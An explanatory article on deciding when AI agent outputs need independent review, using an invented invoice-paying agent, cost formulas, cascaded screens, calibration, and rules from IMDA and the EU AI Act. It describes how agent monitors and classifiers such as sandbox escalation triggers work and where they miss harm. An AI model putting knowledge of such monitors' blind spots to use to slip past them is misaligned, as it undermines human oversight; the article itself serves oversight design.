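# When an AI output needs a second opinion: risk, confidence and novelty as triggers for independent review

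## What a second opinion on AI output is, and what can trigger one

A second opinion on AI output is a check of a model's work by a person or another AI model before anyone relies on it. Organisations want these checks because language models make mistakes that can look just like good work. Checking takes time, so organisations also need rules for which outputs to check.

An invented wholesale company runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps, in its accounts department. The agent handles about 400 supplier invoices a day, answers routine emails, and occasionally changes the payment system's code, for instance when a bank alters its file format. Its invoice work resembles that of a real product. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, extracts the details from each PDF, looks up the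 supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and waits for a person. Any supplier record it creates stays blocked until a person clears it. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the product only drafts invoices, and a person must approve each draft before posting, whereas the wholesaler's agent can also pay invoices.

Having people check every AI output would take a lot of time. *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which compares language models with human reviewers of legal invoices, allows a rough estimate. Its human reviewers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice, so checking 400 invoices a day would take 22 to 35 hours, or full-time work for three or four people. Even if supplier invoices take a quarter of the time, they would fill most or all of one person's day, and emails and code would still need checking. Agents that work through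 long chains of steps make this worse, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve each action in such a chain. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

With no checks, the agent's errors go straight to the bank. It might read $1,840.00 as $184,000, pay an invoice twice, or accept "new bank details" emailed by a thief posing as a supplier. Criminals already use that last trick on human clerks. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts 2025 losses from this type of fraud, known as business email compromise, at $3 billion. That figure measures fraud, not AI error, but it gives a sense of how much money people send because of an email.

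### Generator, reviewer and trigger

The generator is the model that produced the output or proposed the action, and the reviewer is the second model or person that checks it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses the same two terms for a pair of language models. To escalate is to pass an output or a decision to a reviewer instead of acting on it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) write that an agent that fails to escalate when it is uncertain or wrong spreads errors at scale, while an agent that always escalates saves nobody any work.

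Review is independent when the reviewer did not produce the output and does not simply adopt the generator's reasoning. An agent that rereads its own draft in the same conversation is not independent. A clerk who accepts the agent's explanation for a supplier match without opening the invoice is hardly independent either. Even an independent reviewer may be wrong on the same cases as the generator, a tendency called correlated errors.

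A trigger is a condition that sends an output to review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts triggers with approval before every consequential action. With a trigger, the agent runs alone until a warning sign appears. Some triggers can be checked without judging whether the action is correct. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The actions that OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists for review include commands that request wider permissions, network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

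Triggers are only one part of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also covers how developers set limits before an agent starts, plan jointly with it and monitor it while it works. Limits can make some triggers unnecessary, such as a trigger for payroll if the wholesaler's agent has no access to it.

### A finished output, a plan or an action

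The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer can compare a finished output, such as a drafted email or a ledger entry, with the source documents, but may not see the steps that led to it. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a tidy ledger entry that the agent also sent the supplier's bank details to the wrong address. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people therefore have to assess the work while the agent is doing it.

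An agent can submit a plan for review before it acts, such as an outline of how it will rewrite the payment system's file format. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a critic, running on a different model, that comments on a coding assistant's plans, code and tests. GitHub considers the best time for this review to be after planning and before coding, when changing course is still easy. But plans leave out detail, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. The plan "Pay the March invoices from Harlow Packaging" may be sound, but the transfer that follows may still use the wrong account number.

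To stop that transfer, a reviewer has to see the action, including the amount and the account number, just before it runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" if the agent pays first and asks afterwards. Reviewing single actions can also miss harm. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that their reviewer at OpenAI checks only the actions that Codex escalates, so it misses harm done inside the sandbox.

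The reviewer's answer can also take different forms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests a yes or no for straightforward actions and lets the person edit a complex plan. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification. Some reviewers, such as the one in Codex, can refuse, while others only advise. GitHub's critic cannot block anything, and the coding assistant decides what to do with its comments.

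### Review by a model and review by a person

A model reads faster. The fastest model in *Better Bill GPT* took 3.6 seconds per invoice, and at that speed it could read a day's worth of the wholesaler's invoices in 24 minutes. The company could have a second model read every invoice. But that model will also be wrong about some of them, and when it disagrees with the generator, somebody has to resolve the disagreement.

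A person can bring knowledge that isn't in any file, and the authority to decide. The accounts manager may know that Harlow Packaging did change banks last week, or can phone the company and ask. According to Microsoft's documentation, companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by calling the supplier's finance department.

Many systems combine the two in a cascade, where a check that uses few resources handles most outputs and passes the rest to one that uses more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier, a model that only sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, examines each action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the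 user goes back to approving actions by hand. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on), Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves. That advice would cover the wholesaler's payment code.

### Stakes, confidence and novelty

Stakes are how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it. A $180,000 payment has high stakes even if it is very likely to be correct. Risk combines the stakes with the probability of an error. A stakes trigger for the wholesaler might send every payment above $5,000 to a person.

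Confidence triggers use a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. If the agent reads a smudged total on an invoice and scores its reading at 60%, a rule that escalates everything below 90% sends the invoice to a clerk.

Novelty is how much an output's subject or setting differs from past cases, which can be those in the model's training data or those in the organisation's own checked record. The choice matters because an output can be novel by one comparison and not the other. An invoice from a Lithuanian haulier may look ordinary to a model trained on business paperwork but be the first of its kind in the wholesaler's books. The payment system's code may be familiar to the staff but novel to the model, if it is written in an old in-house language that rarely appeared in the training data. A novelty trigger could hold the first invoice from any supplier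 for review.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) joins stakes and confidence in one rule:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \ \text{ or }\ \text{action} \in A_{\text{irreversible}} \ \text{ or }\ \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau$ the confidence threshold, $A_{\text{irreversible}}$ the set of actions that nobody can undo, and $B$ the most the agent may spend alone. The "or" means any one condition is enough. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, also has separate triggers for low confidence and irreversible actions, plus one for an agent stuck in a loop.

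Separate triggers are necessary because an output often sets off one but not the others. Suppose Harlow Packaging, a supplier for ten years, sends its usual quarterly bill for $180,000, and the agent scores its reading at 98%. Only the stakes give a reason to stop. If a driver emails to ask whether the warehouse has free parking and the agent's answer scores 55%, the confidence trigger fires even though the question hardly matters. Deciding whether such an answer is worth a reviewer's time requires a cost calculation. A $300 invoice from an unknown haulier, read at 96%, passes both the spending limit and the confidence threshold. Only a novelty trigger would hold it back, although an invoice from a made-up supplier could look exactly the same.

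The formula has no term for novelty. The IMDA framework comes closer because its checkpoints include atypical behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also lists payments as irreversible actions. If the wholesaler put every payment into $A_{\text{irreversible}}$, the rule would send all of them to review, so it has to define that set more narrowly, perhaps by leaving out small payments to regular suppliers, who can credit a mistake against the next bill.

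### The possible results

Whatever the trigger, each output falls into one of four groups. The invented counts below are for a day when 20 of the 400 invoices contain an error and the triggers send 60 invoices to a clerk.

| Result | What happened | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and caught | A trigger fired and the clerk found the error | 9 |
| Wrong and missed | No trigger fired (8), or the clerk overlooked the error (3) | 11 |
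| Right and delayed | A trigger fired on a correct invoice | 48 |
| Right and left alone | No trigger fired and none was needed | 332 |

A missed error is a wrong output that someone uses because no trigger fired or because the reviewer failed to notice the mistake. A false alarm is a correct output that a trigger or reviewer flags, blocks or wrongly changes. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes, but a clerk who changes a correct account number creates a new error.

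The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer catches. The clerk received 12 wrong invoices and caught 9, a detection rate of 75%. Even so, 11 of the day's 20 errors got through. The clerk missed 3, and the other 8 never triggered a review, so even a perfect reviewer would not have caught them.

### Calibration

How well a confidence trigger works depends on whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 90% are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Suppose the agent gives 200 invoices a score of 90%. If the scores are calibrated, about 180 are right and 20 wrong. If only 150 are right, the agent is overconfident, and a company that pays everything scored 90% or higher lets through 50 errors where it expected 20. If 196 are right, the agent is underconfident, and a company that reviews everything scored 90% or lower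 spends nearly all of that effort on correct invoices.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the scores has the same effect as shifting the threshold. When every score is 8 points too high, a 90% threshold works like an 82% threshold.

Confidence scores can match accuracy on average and still be wrong for particular groups of cases. Suppose an agent gives a score of 80% to each of 100 rent invoices and 100 freight invoices, and gets 98 of the rent invoices and 62 of the freight invoices right. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, but the score is much too low for rent and much too high for freight. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If an agent gives every invoice 90% and is right on 90% of them, its scores are calibrated but don't help a reviewer find the 10% that are wrong.

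### What different kinds of evidence can show

Written rules and product documentation show what a regulator recommends or a vendor intends, but not whether people comply or whether compliance catches errors. For example, Microsoft can require approval of every draft invoice, but the approver may not read each one closely.

Benchmark tests use a fixed set of cases with known answers, so researchers can count missed errors as well as false alarms. But the mix of cases can differ from the mix in real use. Trębacz and colleagues added artificial dangerous actions to their tests because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few real ones. The share of these actions that a reviewer stops doesn't predict what it would stop in, say, an accounts department.

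In a controlled experiment, different reviewers get the same cases, or one reviewer works under different rules, so the researchers can tell what made the difference. However, the setting is artificial. Song used 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, so the number of errors to find was known, but they may not resemble errors that arise unprompted. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment built for the study, where none of them had a project of their own to lose.

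Field trials test a rule in real work and compare the results, though often in a single organisation and for a short time. Records from systems in use cover many more cases, but users usually choose their own settings, and those who choose less checking may differ from the rest in other ways. Records also miss errors that nobody notices. In the payment log, a wrong invoice that the clerk approved looks the same as a correct one.

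An incident proves that a failure can happen and often shows how. It can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because a report of one $184,000 overpayment does not include the number of invoices processed correctly. The most direct way to measure the error rate is a random audit, in which someone closely checks a random sample of outputs, whether or not a trigger fired. Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is wrong, an audit of 100 has about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

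## The cost rule for deciding whether to review

Whether an output should be reviewed depends on how likely it is to be wrong, what an error would cost, what the review costs and how good the reviewer is. A short calculation combines all four by comparing the expected cost of using the output straight away with the expected cost of reviewing it first. An expected cost is the sum of the possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

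### The review threshold

Let $q$ be the probability that an output is right and $L$ the loss if someone uses a wrong one. Using the output without review then has an expected cost of $(1-q)L$. Review costs $c$, and some errors survive it. If the output still has a probability $r$ of being wrong afterwards, the expected cost of reviewing is $c + rL$. Review pays when

$$c + rL < (1-q)L.$$

Dividing by $L$ and rearranging gives a threshold for $q$:

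$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives this rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper is theoretical and tests no system.

With a perfect reviewer, $r$ is zero and the threshold is $1 - c/L$. If a check costs $2 and a wrong payment costs $5,000, the threshold is 99.96%. An invoice that is 99.9% likely to be right falls below the threshold and is worth checking, because its expected loss is $5 and the check costs $2. If the reviewer leaves 1% of outputs wrong, the threshold drops to 98.96%, because the remaining errors cost an average of $50 per invoice, far more than the check itself.

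### Chow's reject option

The version of the rule that assumes a perfect reviewer dates back to at least 1970. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it, and described the rejection rule that gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work Chow published in 1957.

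In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs some fraction of that. The system should answer only if the probability that its best answer is correct is above one minus the rejection cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a rejection cost of 0.2 as an example, which would fit a check that costs $2 and an error that costs $10. The system then answers whenever the probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. A confidence score therefore doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it puts each output on the correct side of the threshold.

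Chow's rule covers only one reason to reject, which is ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A smudged total that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, while an invoice in a format that wasn't in the model's training data is novel. In the novel case, nobody has a good basis for estimating $q$.

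The rule also assumes that whoever receives the rejected case gets it right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* and show that a system should pass a case to a second model when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the call. This is the inequality above with $1-r$ as the reviewer's chance of being right, but $r$ can now vary by case.

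That difference matters for confidence triggers, which use only the generator's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the first model's confidence is as good as the full rule if the second model is equally accurate on every case. The threshold can do badly if the second model is a specialist. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is 60% sure of a freight invoice and 80% sure of a packaging invoice, and the reviewer gets 55% of freight invoices and 99% of packaging invoices right. A confidence threshold sends the freight invoice first, although the reviewer is less likely than the agent to get it right. It also sends cases that nobody can settle, such as a total hidden under a coffee stain. Confidence can also mislead when current cases no longer resemble those the model learned its scores from.

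### Detection rates and false alarms

A fixed $r$ suits a reviewer who redoes the work, such as a clerk who re-enters each invoice and makes a mistake on 1% of them regardless of what the agent wrote. Most reviewers check existing work, so the errors that remain depend on how many it contained. If the reviewer has a detection rate $d$, the share of outputs still wrong after review is $(1-q)(1-d)$, so review prevents an expected loss of $(1-q)dL$.

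False alarms go on the other side. Suppose they affect a share $f$ of correct outputs and cost $F$ each. Review then pays when

$$(1-q)\,d\,L > c + q f F.$$

Solving for the error rate $1-q$ gives the break-even point, above which review is worth its cost:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c + fF}{dL + fF}.$$

Suppose each check costs the wholesaler $2, for about four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. The clerk catches 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct invoices. Each false alarm costs $40 in phone calls and late payment. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a careless clerk who catches only 20% of errors.

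| Loss from one error | Break-even error rate, clerk catches 60% | Same, as a confidence threshold | Break-even error rate, clerk catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 29% | 71% | 67% |
| $200 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 9.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 0.4% |
| $50,000 | 0.013% | 99.987% | 0.04% |

No single confidence threshold suits all of this work. Suppose the company reviews everything scored below 90% and the scores are calibrated. An invoice scored 95%, on which an error would cost $5,000, goes through unreviewed with an expected loss of $250. Review would have cut the expected cost to about $104, including the clerk's time, false alarms and missed errors. The clerk does check an output scored 85% on which an error would cost only $20, and this review raises the expected cost from $3.00 to $4.90.

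The confidence score matters most in the middle rows, because the extremes are easier to decide. If an error costs less than $3.33, this clerk's review costs more than it saves even when the output is certain to be wrong. If an error costs $50,000, the agent would have to be right 99.987% of the time to go unchecked, and showing that would take more than 20,000 audited cases without an error. In practice, the company can ignore the confidence score there and let the stakes alone trigger review.

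The threshold also depends on the quality of the reviewer. The careless clerk triples the break-even error rate for a $5,000 error, to 0.4%. That rate is still low, so even a weak check is worth buying if the alternative is no check at all, but this clerk still misses four errors in five.

### Screening outputs with a cheap check first

The company could also use a cheap screen to decide which outputs the clerk reviews. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) work out the cost of such a cascade for teams of AI agents. Their screen is Jev, a model that returns a decision, such as pass or escalate, but writes no text. A full language model reviews whatever Jev escalates.

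Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that contain an error, $d_s$ the screen's detection rate and $f_s$ the share of correct outputs it escalates by mistake. The share of all outputs that reaches the reviewer is

$$\rho = \pi d_s + (1-\pi) f_s.$$

If the screen costs $C_s$ per output and the reviewer $C_r$, the cascade costs $C_s + \rho C_r$ per output. It is cheaper than sending everything to the reviewer when

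$$C_s < (1-\rho)\,C_r.$$

A screen saves money if it is cheap and passes most outputs. But the errors it passes, a share $\pi(1-d_s)$ of all outputs, never reach the reviewer.

Wang and colleagues measured these rates by planting errors in agents' work on maths and programming tasks. On maths, Jev caught 95% of the corrupted cases and wrongly escalated 4% of the clean ones. A full language model caught 97% and wrongly escalated 1%. A small general-purpose model with 1.7 billion parameters raised no false alarms but caught only 61%, and 45% on programming tasks.

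The small model would look best if only review costs counted. If the wholesaler has 400 invoices a day, 20 of them wrong, and screening costs 5 cents an invoice, a screen with Jev's rates on maths would send about 34 invoices to the clerk and miss one error a day. Screening and review would cost $89, compared with $800 for having the clerk check everything. With the small model's rates, the screen would send only 12 invoices to the clerk and the day would cost $45, but nearly 8 of the 20 wrong invoices would be paid without review. Saving the extra $44 is worthwhile only if errors cost no more than a few dollars each.

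Adding a screen also can't make up for a weak reviewer, because the two detection rates multiply. If the screen catches 95% of errors and the clerk catches 60% of those, together they catch 57% of all errors. The detection rates in the invoice figures come from planted errors in mathematics, and Wang and colleagues note that $\pi$ has to come from records of real work.

In another common kind of cascade, a small model answers the question itself and passes it to a bigger model only when its confidence is low. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared several of these cascades with using the bigger model for everything, on the hardest questions of a maths benchmark. Leaving delay aside, the bigger model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than 10 cents. However, one cascade was still the better choice in most scenarios, even when an error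 cost up to $10,000. Its small model did worse alone than a rival but was better at detecting its own wrong answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 10-cent figure is probably out of date, but a cascade still depends on how well its first stage detects errors.

### How much checking to buy

A clerk can glance at an invoice for ten seconds or compare every line with the purchase order, so the company also has to decide how long to spend on each review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy's operations researchers developed in the 1940s.

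Suppose a draft contains an error with probability $p$, and a reviewer takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find an error. In the model, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - \exp(-V/\kappa)$. If $\kappa$ is five, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the rest in the next five, so each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the one before.

Finding an error saves the loss $L$ but costs a repair $R$, both in minutes here. After $V$ minutes, another minute has a probability of about $(p/\kappa)\exp(-V/\kappa)$ of turning up an error. The reviewer should stop when that probability, multiplied by $L - R$, falls to one minute. Solving for $V$ gives the best checking time:

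$$V^{*} = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p^{\dagger}}, \qquad p^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{L-R}.$$

If $p$ is below $p^{\dagger}$, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 10 hours if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A draft with a 10% chance of error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance for less than a minute.

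Above $p^{\dagger}$, a reviewer who follows the formula lets through the same share of errors, 0.85% in the example, however good the generator is. If the company buys a better generator, a clerk following the formula spends less time checking, and the payments end up no more accurate. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. For example, if the agent halves the search time by displaying the relevant invoice line beside each figure, the share of missed errors also halves.

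These exact results depend on the shape of the search curve. For instance, if a reviewer stops at the first error found, the missed-error rate falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the generator's error rate rises from 2% to 30%. The model also leaves out false alarms and allows at most one error that matters per draft.

What a reviewer believes about the generator matters a great deal. Suppose the reviewer thinks the error rate is $m$ times lower than it really is. If both the true and the believed rates are high enough to justify some checking, the mistake costs

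$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

minutes per draft, counting the later damage. With $m = 10$ and the five-minute search, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of work but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the generator errs ten times more often than it does, loses only 7 minutes. Excess suspicion wastes a limited amount of checking time, while excess trust multiplies the missed errors by ten. An organisation that is unsure of its model's error rate should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

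### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave nine figures covering three companies, taken from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data ended. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or another company's figure. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

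When given the true error rate, the reviewer came close to following the cost rule. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, where checking and not checking cost almost the same, it checked every line about half the time, and at 10% and above it always did. In 96% of these reviews, it used either no lookups or all nine. Partial checks had some value, though, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate test.

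To test over-trust, the reviewer's instructions gave the drafts' error rate as 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error it had missed. When the instructions gave the true rate, the same reviewer missed no errors. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors, using the stated time values.

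The reviewer reasoned correctly from a false error rate. If the rate were 3%, as stated, skipping the check would lose 18 minutes on average, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all the damage came from lines it didn't look up. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

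The test covered one model on one kind of task, with planted errors and the costs spelled out for the model. With 40 drafts, the true increase in missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 percentage points. The result is not direct evidence about human reviewers. But companies do give AI reviewers written instructions like these, and an out-of-date error rate in them would be easy to overlook.

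The same study includes a case where review didn't help. The small model made no errors when it drafted 140 briefs without review. Drafting with the small model and reviewing with the larger one cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone, and neither arrangement produced any errors.

### Losses that nobody knows exactly

An organisation needs a figure for $L$ to apply the rule, and few have one. Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate it, using medical diagnosis as an example. They take $500,000 as the average payout in a malpractice suit and assume one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, with two thirds of suits involving a real error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives a loss of $333 per error. Every step is rough, and the estimate leaves out patients who suffer from a wrong diagnosis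 but never sue.

A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. The wholesaler can use the rule to calculate how large the loss must be for review to be worth its cost. If 2% of invoices are wrong and the reviewer is the clerk who catches 60% of errors, that loss is $330. The accounts manager may not know whether a misdirected payment costs $2,000 or $9,000, but either is well above $330, so review is worthwhile. For the same reason, Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best choice over a range of possible losses, and they find that it often stays the same across a wide range. If an organisation can't estimate even a range, it can fix the share of cases it will send to review and do the best it can within that limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes this approach, limiting rejection rates so that no cost figures are needed.

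The rule also treats each output's losses as separate, but errors often share a cause. If the agent saves a wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. If a $20 error repeats on 50 invoices before anyone notices, it costs $1,000, and the break-even error rate for reviewing the first invoice drops from 29% to 0.7%. This is a good reason to review changes to supplier records more strictly than single payments.

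If the rule selects 90 invoices and the clerk has time to review only 60, the company has to rank them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the ranking should reflect both how likely an error is and how much a reviewer can correct.

### Rare catastrophes

Expected-cost estimates are unreliable when the harm is enormous and very unlikely. Suppose the worst error the agent could make in changing the payment code would cost the wholesaler $10 million. If the chance of that error is one in 100,000 per change, the expected loss is $100, and a $4 review that catches 60% of such errors is well worth it. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected loss is $1 and the review isn't worth it. The company will never make enough changes to learn from its own records which estimate is right, so it has to decide based on a guess.

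An average is also a poor guide for a company that a single loss would bankrupt, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from the savings on skipped reviews. Lonkar therefore adds hard limits to the cost rule. The organisation first sets a maximum error rate for each critical item, such as amounts and account identifiers, and then looks for the cheapest review policy that stays within those limits. If no policy does, the system may not run without review, however good its average is. Lonkar also proves that a weighted average of quality scores can always rank one system above another even though it does worse on the one item that matters. Setting the limits requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, which no formula supplies, but the limits stop the savings on many correct outputs from offsetting one disastrous error.

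### Delay

Waiting for a reviewer costs something even when the output is right. If the delay costs $D$ per reviewed output, it joins the review cost:

$$(1-q)\,d\,L > c + D + q f F.$$

For most invoices the cost of delay, $D$, is close to zero, because a supplier with 30-day terms won't notice a day's wait. If a delay costs $10 per invoice, the break-even error rate for a $5,000 error rises from 0.13% to 0.47%.

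In other kinds of work, the main drawback of review can be delay. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer for an automatic ransomware detector. The model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases. The average decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and the slowest 5% of decisions took more than 22 seconds, during which real ransomware could go on encrypting files. The average cost of analysis doubled. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by 0.004. That looks like a poor trade unless a missed attack is extremely expensive.

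Delay can also change which arrangement is best. In Zellinger and Thomson's comparison, the bigger model was slower. When they priced waiting at 50 cents a minute, the cost per error above which it was better to use the bigger model for everything rose from 10 cents to $10. At $10 a minute, it rose to $1,000.

### Harm that falls on someone else

The result depends heavily on whose losses go into $L$. Lijo describes the cost of a missed error as "paid by someone, often someone else". *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how carefully to check AI output by weighing their own effort against their own loss from a failure, while the employer has a different and usually larger loss. The worker may rationally check too little, without being lazy or overconfident. The model also predicts that a small difference in how well someone can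 spot errors can move them from checking properly to not checking at all.

The wholesaler's clerk might suffer the equivalent of $50 in embarrassment over a missed $5,000 error. If the other costs stay the same, checking benefits the clerk only when more than 12.5% of invoices are wrong, but it benefits the company once more than 0.13% are. A bonus for invoices processed per hour would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

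The company can be in the same position as the clerk when its mistakes harm outsiders. Suppose the agent emails a supplier's bank details to the wrong address. The mistake may cost the wholesaler $20 in apologies and the supplier $5,000 in fraud. If the wholesaler counted only its own loss, it would review such emails when more than 29% of them were wrong, but it should count both losses and review them when more than 0.13% are wrong. A law can close that gap by making the wholesaler pay for the supplier's loss, or by requiring review regardless of the wholesaler's own calculation.

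## Written rules that require review when stakes are high

A law, an official framework or a company policy can require review regardless of whether it is worth the effort. Such rules usually specify which actions, uses or sums of money trigger review, not the probability of an error. They show what legislators, regulators and companies think needs checking, but not how well the checks work.

Some rules cover single actions, such as a payment, while others require someone to assess a whole system before it goes into use. The wholesaler's invoice system could pass an assessment in March, and the agent could still make payments in April that nobody looks at.

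### Money

IMDA's framework for AI agents, which is guidance, not law, lists actions a person should approve before the agent carries them out, including "making payments". Elsewhere it describes a looser arrangement in which the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount". At the wholesaler, a person would approve all 400 invoices a day under the strict version and only the large ones under the looser version.

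The framework doesn't specify an amount, but a company can estimate one with the cost rule if it knows its agent's error rate. If the clerk catches 60% of errors and a wrong payment loses its full value, a $5,000 limit is about right when one payment in 750 is wrong. When 2% are wrong, review is worthwhile from $330 upwards, so a $5,000 limit lets through many payments that the clerk should see.

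A limit on each payment also leaves a gap, because small payments add up. A thief who knows the limit can send four invoices for $4,900 each and collect $19,600 without review. Limits on totals are harder to get around. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent is one of IMDA's case studies, sets one before every monthly run. The human resources director authorises a ceiling on the combined bank transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a margin, and caps on expense claims. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so no model has to judge the individual payments. But a ceiling on the total can't catch an error that leaves the total unchanged, such as two employees' salaries being swapped.

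Long before AI, accounts departments required one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. If an AI agent enters the payment and a clerk releases it, only one person has looked at it. In banking, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk also called for models to be validated by people who neither built nor used them. This validation covers the system, not each payment it later makes.

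### Legal exposure

IMDA recommends human approval for "final decisions in high-risk domains", such as healthcare and law, and for "actions that may trigger liability". The second condition matters to the wholesaler even when the agent makes no payment. If the agent replies "Yes, we accept the new price list", that email could bind the company for a year, and a money limit wouldn't stop it. But the condition is hard to apply as written, because almost any email to a supplier might create some liability. The company would have to turn it into a list of specific actions, such as accepting terms, admitting fault and replying to legal threats.

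Companies in the framework's case studies leave the final decision to people. At Bank of Singapore, AI agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and designated staff validate them. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has people do the shortlisting and final selection.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". The label depends on what a system is for, not on how often it errs. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The article does not require them to approve every output.

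Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a camera feed, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons", both trained and authorised for the task, have checked it separately, so a second AI model doesn't count. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to a recital of the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act exempts policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

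These duties don't apply yet. The amended Act moves their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A list of uses can leave out a system whose errors are expensive. Paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses, so Article 14 would not normally cover the wholesaler's agent, even when it pays out $180,000. The article probably would apply if the company used the same model to rank job applicants.

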